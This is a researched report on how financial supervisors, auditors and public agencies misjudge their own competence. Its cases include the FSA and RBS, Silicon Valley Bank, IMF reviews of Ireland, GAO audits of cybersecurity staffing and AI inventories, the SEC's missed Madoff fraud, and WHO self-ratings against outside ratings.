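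Internal auditors at the Financial Services Authority (FSA) concluded that its supervision of Northern Rock was an extreme case and did not reflect how it generally supervised large firms. Rosemary Hilary, the director of internal audit, said the review supported the FSA's general approach and that the problem was mainly how staff had applied it. The board reaffirmed its regulatory philosophy. The Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) failed just over six months later.

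### Royal Bank of Scotland

The government put £45.5 billion into RBS to prevent its collapse. The Financial Services Authority's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) gave almost the opposite diagnosis from the one the auditors had given for Northern Rock. It found that, with one exception, the RBS supervisors had largely done what the FSA's senior managers expected of them with the resources they had, and that the supervisory approach itself was flawed.

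The auditors in 2008 had found real faults but had endorsed a framework that was itself at fault. Internal auditors who check whether staff have followed the rules will find staff who haven't, but will not necessarily find out that the rules are wrong. The regulator whose framework lists only 16 of the 20 competences it needs has the same problem. The 2008 auditors did look somewhat beyond compliance, recommending better financial analysis and more attention to liquidity, which is a bank's ability to pay out cash when people ask for it.

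In a June 2005 letter to the prime minister, Tony Blair, the FSA's chairman, Callum McCarthy, presented it as good news that the FSA applied only a fraction of the resources to its largest banks that US regulators applied to banks of similar size. Six people supervised RBS in August 2007, and 23 did by the time of the 2011 report.

The FSA's leaders knew how few supervisors it had but did not think it needed more. If Blair had asked for the kind of self-assessment that Donelan requested from Ofcom, the FSA could have given accurate staff numbers and truthfully reported that they matched what it thought it needed. It had misjudged how much competence it needed, which is much harder for an outsider to check than a headcount.

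The FSA assumed that financial markets were inherently stable and that international rules on capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses, would by themselves keep banks sound. Regulators, bankers and politicians in many countries shared these mistaken beliefs, so an external assessment by another leading regulator in 2006 might well have praised the FSA for its efficiency.

It also shows how hard it can be to tell whether supervisors failed to notice a problem or noticed it and said nothing. Politicians were demanding "light touch" regulation, and the Financial Services Authority thinks that proposing tougher supervision before the summer of 2007 would have met extensive complaints about heavy-handedness. An official who doubted the approach would have had good reason to keep quiet.

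The light approach also affected how supervisors judged the bank's managers. Supervisors formed fairly informal views of managers' competence, based largely on how well they engaged with the FSA's priorities at the time, such as its campaign for the fair treatment of customers. Managers who cooperated were likely to seem competent, and the review team thought this could have given supervisors false reassurance.

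In each of their three major assessments of RBS between 2005 and 2007, supervisors rightly worried that its controls might not keep up with its growth. But they did not examine the bank in enough detail to find specific faults, and did not press it hard enough to deal with the risks. Then in 2007 RBS led a very large takeover bid for the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. The FSA had no duty to approve such takeovers and no set method for examining them. That autumn it concluded that RBS would run short of cash only in an extreme scenario, which it considered very unlikely. A year later RBS depended on emergency loans from the Bank of England.

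### The New York Fed

In the spring of 2009 William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a former banker, to investigate how the bank had supervised other banks before the crisis. Beim wrote the report with Christopher McCurdy, a New York Fed official, and eight of its senior staff helped. Beim and McCurdy wrote that the New York Fed had been too deferential to the banks it supervised, that examiners were afraid to contradict their superiors, and that the search for consensus had weakened the examiners' findings.

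The problem here was mostly that staff did not report what they noticed. Some examiners at the New York Fed understood the weaknesses in the banks and in their own institution, but the institution as a whole did not act as though it knew. If leaders and examiners had both answered a survey honestly, the leaders would have rated the institution's competence much higher than the examiners would have.

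It is harder to document what the New York Fed's leaders thought of its capability before the crisis than it is for the FSA, but they had at least sought outside advice. PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) recounts that they hired Beim in 1997 to study how to improve their examinations. He advised them to spend more time understanding the banks' businesses and to monitor banks continuously instead of relying on a single year-end examination. They turned to him again twelve years later.

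Beim says his team could be candid in 2009 because the report was supposed to remain internal. A request for confidential treatment ran along the bottom of its pages. This is awkward for governments that want regulators to report their gaps publicly, because a regulator may leave out the kind of thing Beim's team included if it expects the public, the press and the firms it supervises to read its self-assessment.

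Reporting candidly in confidence did not necessarily change much either. In 2014 journalists released recordings that Carmen Segarra, a former New York Fed examiner, had secretly made at work. The recordings suggested that the deference had continued after the report. The New York Fed rejected her allegations.

### Silicon Valley Bank

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 tested how well the lessons of 2008 had lasted. The bank served technology companies and their investors, and its assets grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. On 9 March, customers withdrew more than $40 billion. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, and the Californian authorities closed it.

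The Federal Reserve was Silicon Valley Bank's main federal supervisor, and delegated the day-to-day work to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. Every year, staff of the Federal Reserve Board in Washington grade each regional Reserve Bank's supervision as "Strong", "Effective", "Marginally Effective" or "Requires Improvement". These grades are a written record of how the Federal Reserve judged its own competence. The table compares San Francisco's grades with the ratings that supervisors gave Silicon Valley Bank, where 1 is best and 5 is worst.

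| Year | San Francisco's supervision of regional banks | San Francisco's supervision of large banks | Silicon Valley Bank's management | Silicon Valley Bank's liquidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Effective | Effective | 2 | 1 |
| 2020 | Strong | Effective | 2 | 1 |
| 2021 | Strong | Effective | 2 | 1 |
| 2022 | Effective | Strong | 3 | 2 |

The San Francisco Fed supervised many banks, so its programme as a whole could earn a good grade despite poor work on one of them. But in 2022 the Board's staff also singled out the Silicon Valley Bank team for its "superior ability". Board staff who grade a Reserve Bank's supervision also help to supervise the large banks and agree their ratings, so the grades are closer to a self-assessment than to an independent review.

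The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, a summary of its review of the bank's failure, concluded that supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank was, and that when they did identify problems, they did not make the bank fix them quickly enough.

Until 2021 the problem was mainly that supervisors did not notice. One examiner would typically cover the bank's liquidity, interest-rate exposure and investments. The guidelines called for only a light examination of the bank's liquidity because it already had the top liquidity rating. A light examination was unlikely to find anything that would change that rating, so the bank was likely to keep it.

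A more experienced team took over when the bank became large enough to need closer supervision. The team started a liquidity examination in August 2021, with help from specialists across the Federal Reserve, and had issued six findings by November. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, the bank's practices fell short of guidance that applied to banks of any size, so the earlier examiners could have raised the same weaknesses. The bank had grown, so the comparison between the teams is imperfect, but it fits the double burden. The earlier examiners gave the bank's liquidity the top mark, and they could not have learned from their own work that a better team would disagree.

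In other cases supervisors noticed a problem but didn't formally report it. In their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, they found weaknesses in how the bank managed interest rate risk, but they issued no formal finding on it until November 2022. Staff had felt pressure since about 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising them. In 2021 supervisors told the bank to expect an informal enforcement agreement about its information technology, then dropped the matter because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

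Sometimes supervisors reported a problem and little happened. The new team considered downgrading the bank's governance in November 2021, but its predecessors had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier, and officials decided they needed more evidence to overturn that rating. The downgrade came in August 2022. An informal enforcement agreement was supposed to follow, but it was still a draft when the bank failed. On 1 December 2022 the supervisory team sent senior officials in San Francisco and Washington a memo warning that liquidity was the bank's greatest exposure in a recession.

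Some lessons of 2008 had lasted. After that crisis, regulators made banks run internal stress tests, which model whether a bank would have enough cash in an emergency. In August 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's test identified a shortfall of roughly $18 billion over 30 days. But the bank's managers called this an "operational shortfall", supervisors accepted the description, and the bank's official liquidity rating remained satisfactory.

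Other lessons had faded. The Federal Reserve steadily added supervisory staff between 2009 and 2016. Over the next six years, the banking industry's assets grew by 37% while supervisory staff fell by 3%, so each supervisor had about 41% more assets to cover. The reviewers also criticised a "consensus-driven environment" in which supervisors kept accumulating evidence instead of acting. Beim and McCurdy had made much the same complaint about the New York Fed fourteen years earlier.

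### The IMF as an outside assessor

Supervisors can ask outsiders to look for what they have missed, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) provides this kind of review for whole economies. Its staff normally hold annual "Article IV" consultations with member governments, and they examine countries' banks and regulators in more depth under the Financial Sector Assessment Program. Before 2008, IMF economists mostly agreed with the authorities of the richest countries that those countries' financial systems were sound.

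In its 2011 evaluation, the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office attributed much of what the IMF had missed to groupthink. IMF staff were a cohesive group of macroeconomists who mostly believed that markets would discipline themselves and that crises were unlikely in advanced economies. They also deferred to the authorities they assessed in these countries, and felt uncomfortable challenging central banks that had better access to data and employed many highly qualified economists. They were more willing to assess smaller and emerging economies harshly, even though the data on some of these were worse.

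Dissent was also risky. Several senior staff thought expressing strong contrarian views could "ruin one's career", while nobody suffered for a conventional assessment that turned out to be wrong. Staff also expected managers to side with a powerful government in a dispute. The evaluators found little sign of overt pressure from the United States, but some other large countries pushed hard to tone down critical messages, and many staff censored themselves without being asked.

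The IMF was overconfident about its methods too. The economic model it used most for policy discussions included money and asset markets in only the most rudimentary way. Reviewers had been asking the IMF since the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s to pay more attention to the links between banks and the wider economy, so in one sense the gap was known and nobody had closed it. But the economics profession had no good framework for analysing these links, and many IMF economists didn't think financial issues were central, so they could have described the gap without seeing why it was urgent.

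The IMF Independent Evaluation Office held that a lack of data was not a core reason for what the IMF had missed. IMF staff had ignored or misread much of the data they had, including figures on credit growth and household debt. The teams that assessed advanced countries usually got the information they asked for. The IMF had also praised some countries' financial systems despite a shortage of data.

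The IMF Independent Evaluation Office published a response from IMF staff with its evaluation. Staff accepted that the IMF had failed to warn of the crisis and agreed with the thrust of the recommendations, but disputed some of the explanation. They argued that "groupthink" was as much a description of what happened as an explanation of it. In their view, staff had arguably considered contrarian views but wrongly judged the evidence against those views to be stronger. They also argued that more diversity or financial expertise would not necessarily have helped, because most financial experts, whatever their background, also missed the crisis. The few people the evaluators cited as having foreseen it were macroeconomists with doctorates from American and British universities.

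They also insisted that data gaps had severely hampered them. They lacked information on banks' off-balance-sheet risks and on how institutions were connected, and national supervisors resisted sharing what they knew. With better data, they might have been able to tell whether complex securities were spreading risk or concentrating it.

The staff are probably right that this information would have helped, but lacking it doesn't excuse their confidence. An assessor that cannot tell whether risk is spreading or concentrating should say so, and should not praise a country for spreading risk well. The staff's point about groupthink is stronger. If they weighed the dissenting arguments and rejected them, inviting more dissent, as the evaluators recommended, may achieve less than the evaluators expected.

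The evaluators wanted the IMF to err more often on the side of emphasising risks. Staff replied that this would produce more false alarms, that warnings might become a formality, and that governments would pay less attention to them. A regulator that lists almost everything as a gap in its understanding faces the same trade-off.

### Ireland

In Ireland, an outside assessor collected much of the right evidence and still reached the wrong conclusion. In the late 1990s Ireland had one of the fastest-growing economies in the developed world. From about 2002 its growth depended increasingly on a property boom. Banks funded the boom with cheap foreign borrowing, and the government came to rely on the tax revenue from it.

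*The IMF's Role in Ireland* (Donovan 2016), a background paper for the IMF's evaluation office, describes how IMF staff worried early about Irish house prices, which rose by almost 150% between 1995 and 2000. In 2000, staff pointed out that no industrial country in the previous twenty years had seen increases on this scale without a later fall. They studied almost 40 booms in other countries. Where prices had risen by at least 14% a year after inflation, prices then lost an average of 40% of the gain within four years, excluding Finland.

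This was enough to work out a rough warning. Irish house prices more than quadrupled between 1995 and 2006, from an index of 100 to roughly 400, a gain of 300. Losing 40% of that gain would take the index down by 120 to 280, a fall of 30%. This is only a scenario, because it ignores inflation and because Ireland's boom had lasted longer and slowed since 2000. But anyone assessing the banks could have asked what a 30% fall would do to them.

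The Irish authorities replied that rising incomes, immigration and low interest rates justified most of the increase. The IMF's models could not resolve the disagreement because their results depended on which years were included. In 2003 staff estimated that houses were overvalued by 16.5%, but the estimate rose to more than 50% when they left out the boom years and used only data from 1976 to 1997. Including the boom years lowered the estimate because it raised the level of prices that the model treated as normal.

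The IMF examined Ireland's financial sector in depth in 2000 and updated the assessment in 2006, near the height of the boom. The update gave a positive outlook for the financial system and reported that in stress tests the major banks had enough capital to withstand a range of shocks. Two years later, the Irish government had to guarantee nearly all of the domestic banks' liabilities.

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office notes that stress tests of this period typically left out liquidity shocks and second-round effects, in which the damage from a shock causes further damage. In Ireland, a fall in house prices would put builders out of work, some of them would default on their loans, and banks would lend less, which would push prices down further. Meanwhile the government would lose property taxes just as the banks needed rescuing. Assuming that the economy and the property market would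 hold up could therefore make both the banks and the public finances look sound. Nobody explicitly discussed the tests' limitations, and a number of officials and IMF staff later thought the tests could have encouraged complacency as a result.

The IMF reported that Irish houses were overpriced but did not recognize how much damage a fall in prices would do. Donovan blames insufficiently rigorous analysis and the IMF's relationship with the Irish authorities, who were reluctant to consider severe scenarios and whom the IMF did not challenge. The IMF had also shifted resources away from smaller members of the euro area. It held no consultation with Ireland in 2008, and its staff had little substantive contact with the authorities between mid-2007 and early 2009. In December 2010 Ireland asked the IMF for a loan of about $30 billion.

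In 2006 the Irish authorities and the IMF agreed that the banks were sound. Their agreement was weak evidence, because they largely shared the same assumptions and neither had tested those assumptions against a severe downturn.

### Reviewing only the failures

Everyone who wrote these reviews already knew the outcome. When the FSA published its summary on Northern Rock, the finance professor Varma remarked in a blog post, *FSA Review of Northern Rock Supervision*, that it is always possible to criticise supervisors with hindsight. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) to its Silicon Valley Bank review includes a similar caveat and adds that staff wrote the report in under seven weeks, so more work might have changed the conclusions.

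Hindsight makes it easier to see which of Silicon Valley Bank's problems mattered most. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed. Six concerned liquidity and one concerned interest rates, and it is now obvious that these seven deserved urgent attention. But about a dozen others concerned computer systems and data security. If a cyberattack had caused the failure, reviewers would have asked why supervisors had spent so much time on liquidity.

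This is less of a problem for documents that predate a failure, such as McCarthy's 2005 letter, the Board's grades for San Francisco and the IMF's papers on Irish house prices. Hindsight still influenced which documents the reviewers quoted, but the documents' contents are good evidence of what people believed at the time.

It is also easier to admit to a gap when it belonged to your predecessor. The frankest criticism of the FSA's approach came under Adair Turner, who became chairman in September 2008, after others had designed that approach. Michael Barr, who requested the Silicon Valley Bank review, joined the Federal Reserve in 2022, and the reviewers put part of the blame on policy changes made before he arrived. This doesn't make either review wrong, and both had some outside scrutiny. Two specialist advisers gave Parliament's Treasury Committee evidence on the FSA's RBS report, according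 to UK Parliament's *Memorandum on FSA's report into failure of RBS published* (2011), and the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) covered the same supervision separately. The FSA's 2011 report also stated that the vast majority of the necessary changes had already been made, a new self-assessment that no crisis had yet tested.

A more basic limitation is that these cases were all chosen because something went wrong. Suppose 60 of 100 supervisory teams overrate their own competence. Three of the 60 have a bank fail, as does one of the other 40. Reviewers who study the four failures will find that three of the teams had overrated themselves. Now suppose only 30 of the 100 teams overrate themselves, but three of them still have a bank fail, as does one of the other 70. Reviewers will again find overrating in three cases out of four,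 so their reports can't show how common overrating is among all supervisors.

The FSA's auditors partly avoided this by looking at five other firms, which let them say that the supervision of Northern Rock was unusually poor. But the supervision of RBS was fairly ordinary by the FSA's standards, and other large British banks that the FSA supervised in the same way survived, so misplaced confidence among supervisors was evidently much more common than bank failure.

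Studying only failures can also make supervisors look worse than they are. The gaps that the British authorities identified in 2004 attracted the National Audit Office's attention because a bank later failed and the authorities struggled to deal with it. If another authority had identified similar gaps, acted on them and avoided a crisis, nobody would have commissioned an inquiry. To estimate how often supervisors misjudge themselves, researchers need ratings that exist whether or not a bank has failed, such as countries' scores against the Basel Core Principles, the international standards for banking supervision.

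## What do auditors find when they check an agency's account of its own skills?

Auditors check many agencies where nothing has gone wrong, so they can show how common an error is, which reviews of failed banks can't. They also test specific written claims, such as how many security specialists an agency employs.

Two kinds of auditor do most of this work in the United States. An inspector general runs an office inside a department or agency, audits and investigates it, and reports to its head and to Congress. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), like Britain's National Audit Office, sits outside the departments it audits and reports to the legislature. Both can see internal files and staff records that academics rarely get, but neither can force an agency to follow its recommendations.

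### How auditors test a claim

Auditors usually compare the agency with a written standard, such as a law, an official guideline or a list of job roles. They interview staff to learn what staff believe and read files to see what staff did. To estimate how often records are wrong, they check each record in a random sample against another document.

*Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009) describes an unusually thorough investigation to a US Senate committee. Kotz was the inspector general of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, and he investigated why it had missed a huge fraud by the financier Bernard Madoff. His office searched about 3.7 million e-mails, interviewed 122 people and read the papers from nine SEC examinations of Madoff's firms. It also got trading records from independent bodies and hired consultants to repeat parts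 of the examinations. Failed and mislabelled backup tapes still left substantial gaps in the e-mails, and Kotz had to hire a second firm to recover some of the missing messages.

### Counting cybersecurity staff

GAO's *Cybersecurity Workforce* (2019) is the strongest direct test of whether agencies can describe their own skills. A 2015 law had required US agencies to label each post involving information technology (IT) or cybersecurity with a code for its role, then use the codes to identify which roles they were short of. The codes came from a standard list of 52 roles, such as software developer. Posts with no IT or cybersecurity work got the code 000.

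By May 2018, the 24 major departments and agencies that GAO reviewed had assigned codes to over 99% of the filled posts in their entire workforce. But 22 of them had given the code 000 to some of their IT management posts, whose main requirement is knowledge of IT. This affected 15,779 of 81,885 posts, or about 19%.

GAO called these posts "likely" miscoded because a few might have been legitimate exceptions. To check, its auditors chose six agencies with high, medium and low spending on cybersecurity, drew 20 IT management posts at random from each, and compared the codes with the job descriptions. Of the 120 codes, 63 did not match the description and 46 did. The agencies could not produce descriptions for the other 11.

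| Agency | IT management posts | Share coded as non-IT | Sampled posts with a mismatched code | Descriptions missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 37,915 | 5% | 5 of 20 | 4 |
| Homeland Security | 4,872 | 28% | 10 of 20 | 0 |
| State | 797 | 14% | 4 of 20 | 7 |
| General Services Administration | 655 | 86% | 18 of 20 | 0 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 579 | 18% | 7 of 20 | 0 |
| NASA | 452 | 72% | 19 of 20 | 0 |

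Of the 63 mismatched posts, 51 had the code for non-IT work, and the other 12 had one for a different IT role. For example, the State Department had coded a post with a programme manager's duties as a legal adviser.

Just over half of the sampled codes were wrong, but this isn't an estimate for the whole government, or even for these six agencies together. NASA contributed as many posts to the sample as the Defense Department, which has over 80 times as many overall. Weighting each agency's result by its number of posts lowers the error rate to about 29%. That figure depends mostly on 20 posts at the Defense Department, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

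Officials' explanations suggest confusion more than concealment. Officials at ten agencies said they might have used the code 000 by mistake, and officials at 13 hadn't finished checking their codes, they said. Twelve agencies had found the guidance unclear. Seven had used 000 for posts where cybersecurity took up less than a set share of the time, such as a quarter.

The people in these posts and their immediate managers presumably knew what the jobs were. The mistakes were in the central records, which an agency's leaders would use to describe its skills to anyone else. An agency can therefore give a false account of its skills even if everyone in it understands their own work.

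Miscoded or uncoded posts could hide a shortage. Suppose an agency needs 40 security analysts, employs 30 and has 10 vacancies. If it codes half of its analysts as non-IT and doesn't code its vacancies, its records will show 15 analysts and no vacancies, even though it is short of a quarter of the analysts it needs. Six of the 24 agencies had not coded all their vacant posts, and NASA did not track vacant posts at all.

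All 24 agencies still submitted preliminary lists of the roles they most needed to fill. The most common entries were IT project managers, information systems security managers and systems security analysts, each named by 12 agencies. GAO concluded that agencies would struggle to identify their critical shortages until they fixed their codes. It reported an error rate for the records behind the lists, but did not estimate how many real shortages the lists left out or how many entries were wrong.

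GAO also checked the codes against written job descriptions, which can be out of date. Officials at Homeland Security said their codes might reflect tasks set out in other documents, such as performance plans. This objection is reasonable, but none of the six agencies gave GAO further evidence that the disputed codes were right. Even a correct code would show only what someone's job is, not how well they do it.

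Agencies were slower to report on their staff's qualifications than to write procedures for coding posts. In 2018 GAO made 20 recommendations about those procedures, and the agencies carried out all of them within months. It also made ten about reports on whether IT and cybersecurity staff held professional certifications, but by February 2019 the agencies had carried out none of these. NASA objected that no rule required its staff to hold certifications.

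A separate law set Homeland Security an earlier deadline of June 2016 to report its critical cybersecurity needs to Congress. The department still had not addressed that requirement when GAO audited its job coding.

### The examiners who missed Madoff

We can't tell from job codes whether a regulator's staff will recognise which skills a case requires, but the SEC's examinations of Madoff provide evidence. Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, paying existing investors with money from new ones and inventing the profits. Between 1992 and his confession in December 2008, the SEC received six substantive complaints about him. One came in several versions, and by 2005 it listed about 30 warning signs and described a Ponzi scheme as "highly likely". According to Kotz, SEC staff carried out three examinations and two investigations but never checked with an independent third party whether Madoff had made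 the trades he reported.

The consultants whom Kotz hired focused on two examinations, one run from Washington in 2004 and the other from New York in 2005. Their findings appear in the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009). The complaint that prompted the Washington examination questioned whether Madoff was really trading options in the volume he claimed. The examiners instead looked only for front-running, which means trading ahead of a customer's order to profit from it. Managers told the consultants that the group had chosen it because it was the group's area of expertise.

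This choice also made the group's weaknesses harder to notice. The examiners had chosen the question to fit their skills, so they were unlikely to run into work they couldn't do. If asked whether they were competent to carry out the examination they had planned, they could reasonably have said yes.

Neither team had much experience verifying investment returns and account balances, but other people at the SEC did. Managers acknowledged that staff who examined investment advisers would have known to look at the returns and check that the assets existed. Nobody asked them. An accurate inventory of the SEC's skills would have included this skill, so a minister reading it would have seen no gap.

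Some examiners seem to have known that they lacked the expertise for their work. Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff* quotes examiners who told the inspector general that "there was no training" and that they had learned by "trial by fire". One team consisted entirely of lawyers, with experience mostly in general litigation rather than trading. But the examiners gave these accounts after the fraud was exposed, when it was more comfortable to blame inexperience than carelessness.

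Other failures had little to do with missing skills. The Washington examiners knew how to check Madoff's trades, because they drafted a letter asking the body that oversaw securities dealers for independent trading data. They never sent it because they thought the data would take too long to review. In New York, an assistant director contacted the financial institution that Madoff claimed cleared his trades and asked about certain funds' activity. The institution replied that there had been no activity in Madoff's account for the period. The assistant director didn't follow up, and the examiners testified that they never saw the reply.

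One team also thought it might face legal liability if it contacted the "feeder funds" that channelled investors' money to Madoff. A skills survey would not detect a belief like that, because the examiners would have considered it knowledge of the law.

Kotz later told Federal News Network that the SEC's staff had lacked training and experience, and that they "just never believed" Madoff would run a Ponzi scheme. A list of skill gaps could have included the lack of training but not this disbelief. The Washington Times (2009) reported his Senate testimony that junior staff who did have concerns got too little support from their supervisors.

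The consultants got their best evidence by repeating parts of the examinations with the right information, which they showed would have exposed the fraud. They had the advantage of knowing there was a fraud to find, but repeating the work tested the examiners' methods directly, which interviews and file reviews can't do.

Most of the consultants' 37 recommendations were about procedure, such as writing a planning memo, recording interviews and logging examinations so that two offices don't unknowingly examine the same firm. This had happened with Madoff, who told one team about the other. A few recommendations concerned skills. The consultants wanted half of the examination staff to earn an industry qualification within three years, and the SEC to test applicants with practical exercises before hiring them. The SEC's examination office accepted all 37.

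### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that new aircraft designs are safe, but lets manufacturers' employees do some of the certification work. It certified Boeing's 737 MAX under this system. The aircraft had new flight control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which contributed to a crash off Indonesia in 2018 and another in Ethiopia in 2019. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG), which audits the FAA, published its main audit of the certification in February 2021.

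The auditors found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in an existing model of aircraft, and poor communication made the problem worse. As with the supervision of the Royal Bank of Scotland, staff had largely followed a flawed approach.

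The FAA also relied on the manufacturer to tell it which design changes were significant. Boeing did not flag MCAS, so the FAA did not focus on it, according to Gates's (2021) account of the audit, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. If the FAA's engineers had been asked at the time to list what they didn't understand about the aircraft, they would probably have left out MCAS, because nobody had told them it was important. When a regulator relies on a company to tell it where to look, it also needs the company to reveal what the regulator doesn't understand.

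Some of the FAA's other weaknesses were easier to see. According to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021), the FAA lacked the expertise and staff to oversee the Boeing employees who approved parts of the aircraft on its behalf, as earlier investigations had also found. World of Aviation reported that the FAA's Boeing oversight office had just 47 employees.

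People had known about problems with delegation for years. A timeline in Department of Transportation OIG (2020) shows that Boeing, the FAA and the inspector general's own office were all identifying issues while the FAA was certifying the 737 MAX. These issues were not specific to the aircraft, though they may have affected its certification. Congress did not pass a law to strengthen the staffing of the division that oversees Boeing until December 2020, after both crashes. The weaknesses that the British authorities identified in 2004 were also not fixed in time.

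The FAA agreed with all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations in 2021. The audit's entry on the US government's oversight website lists two as still open. One is to update the rule on modified aircraft to cover technological advances. This gap in the rules let the FAA follow its process and still misunderstand MCAS.

### Lists of AI systems

US agencies have to keep AI inventories, which list the AI systems they use, and auditors have repeatedly found mistakes in them. An agency should find it easier to list these systems than to list what it doesn't understand about AI, because somebody bought or built each system.

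For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), auditors reviewed the AI inventories of 23 civilian agencies. Three reported no uses of AI, and the other 20 reported about 1,200, most of which were still at the planning stage. Only five of the 20 gave full information on every use. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate entries, and two had listed systems that they later decided were not AI. Some of the errors were small, such as failing to state what stage a project had reached, so a flawed inventory doesn't necessarily mean that an agency had lost track of its AI. Homeland Security sent GAO its next inventory to show that it had fixed the problem, but the auditors still found gaps.

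The Small Business Administration published no AI inventory from 2021 to 2024. Its officials told GAO that this was partly because they believed they had no AI systems that qualified, but they had at least one in use, as Hansen reported for the trade publication MeriTalk. They also blamed staff turnover and a lack of documentation, and could not fully explain what had happened. The agency kept an internal inventory in 2024 but did not publish it, so it had trouble both knowing what it used and reporting what it knew. The 2019 cybersecurity audit found that the agency had coded 36% of its IT management posts as non-IT, almost twice the overall rate.

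The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), uses AI much more heavily. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its inventory contained 126 active uses in June 2025. More than a quarter of the entries lacked an explanation of how the AI was supposed to benefit the agency, according to a GAO blog post. The inventory also left out several tools that officials said they were using to help build criminal cases. Those officials clearly knew about the tools, so the IRS had failed to collect this information rather than to notice that it used AI.

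The IRS's knowledge of its own skills was worse. GAO found that staff cuts had left the agency without enough skilled employees to support its AI tools or develop new ones, and that it had no workforce plan to identify the skills it needed. Without such a plan, the IRS had no systematic way to tell which skills it was losing as people left. It could count departures, but losing 20 people who do similar work may do less harm than losing the only two who understand a particular model. The IRS agreed with all eight GAO recommendations, including one to identify its skills gaps, according to Accounting Today's *IRS AI projects fall by the wayside due to staff cuts*.

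The IRS and the Small Business Administration mainly use AI and don't regulate it. The 2023 audit touched on regulation because some agencies had to review their legal authority over uses of AI in their fields and plan how to exercise it. GAO told the departments of Agriculture, Homeland Security and the Interior to do this review. It also found that the White House science office had never communicated which agencies the requirement applied to. An agency that doesn't know the requirement applies to it is unlikely to report that it lacks the skills to meet it.

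Auditors would also have trouble repeating the 2019 test for AI staff, because without agreed job categories they have no codes to check against job descriptions. The government's personnel office was supposed to create or update an occupational category for AI work. By May 2024 it had estimated the number of AI posts but still had no category for them.

### What a written standard leaves out

Auditors can easily find a missing workforce plan, an unfilled post or a blank field in an inventory, because a standard calls for something the agency doesn't have. They are less likely to find a gap that neither the agency nor the standard names.

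The 2019 audit contains a small example of this. Officials at three agencies said that some of their IT posts did not fit any of the 52 roles on the standard list. GAO's auditors disagreed. They matched the duties of posts at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to roles on the list, and thought that the Treasury's specialists in managing encryption keys would fit under "communications security manager". The auditors were probably right, since the agencies had made many other coding errors. But an auditor who assigns every unusual post to the nearest existing role will struggle to notice when the list needs a new one.

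The investigators of the Madoff and 737 MAX cases went beyond checking compliance. They found that examiners had asked the wrong question and that a certification process had a gap, but they knew where to look because a fraud and two crashes had already happened. The routine audits covered many agencies and produced error rates, but for simpler matters such as job codes and inventory entries. None of these audits measures how often the more serious kind of gap occurs across agencies that have not had a disaster.

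Auditors may also know too little about AI to spot what an agency has missed. In its *AI Strategy* (August 2026), GAO rated itself in five areas on a scale from "foundational" through "developing" to "advanced". It rated itself "foundational" in data and infrastructure and "developing" in the other four areas, including its workforce. It was still preparing AI courses for its staff, who are supposed to learn how to audit other agencies' changing uses of AI. Its senior technology officials had not yet helped identify what AI staff it needed. Five months earlier, GAO had criticised the IRS for having no plan to do much the same.

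The comparison is a little unfair to GAO. It already had a laboratory for testing AI tools and a staff network that had worked on AI audits since 2023. The strategy is also mostly about how GAO will use AI in its own work, so a low rating doesn't necessarily mean its auditors are bad at examining other people's AI. The ratings are GAO's own, and it plans to develop measures to support them before it updates the strategy in 2027. But GAO is one of the best-resourced audit offices in the world, and many others probably know less about AI.

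## Do self-ratings match outside ratings, and does either predict performance?

Audits can show that an agency's records are wrong, but they rarely measure how well the agency judges its overall ability. Measuring that requires many institutions that rate themselves and outsiders who rate them on the same scale. The best data of this kind come from public health.

The International Health Regulations require 196 states to be able to detect and respond to health emergencies that could cross borders. Every year each state rates its own capacity and sends the scores to the World Health Organization (WHO). Since 2016, a state can also invite a team of experts to rate it in a Joint External Evaluation. The WHO added these evaluations after the West African Ebola epidemic, when many review panels concluded that self-assessment was flawed (Tsai and Turbat, 2020, *Is countries' transparency associated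 with gaps between countries' self and external evaluations*).

The comparison with AI oversight is loose, because these states are rating laboratories, hospitals and emergency plans, not their understanding of an industry. But governments now ask AI regulators to do something similar. An official fills in a form about the institution's capability for a higher authority, and money may depend on it.

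### Thirteen points apart

Both assessments rate indicators of capacity, such as laboratory testing or risk communication, from 1 to 5. Multiplying a rating by 20 gives a score out of 100. Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity*, paired scores from the same calendar year on indicators that measure the same thing. This gave them 1,445 pairs from 108 external evaluations in 93 states between 2016 and 2023.

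The self-ratings were 13.2 points higher than the outside ratings on average, or about two-thirds of a level. They were higher on 25 of the 29 matched indicators. The widest gaps, of more than 20 points, were in early warning surveillance, emergency response and infection control.

The researchers work for the WHO, which designed both assessments, so they have some interest in the two agreeing. External evaluation is also voluntary and requires money and an available team. Only two of the 108 evaluations took place in the Americas. States that do not want an external evaluation are missing from the data, and their self-ratings could be less accurate.

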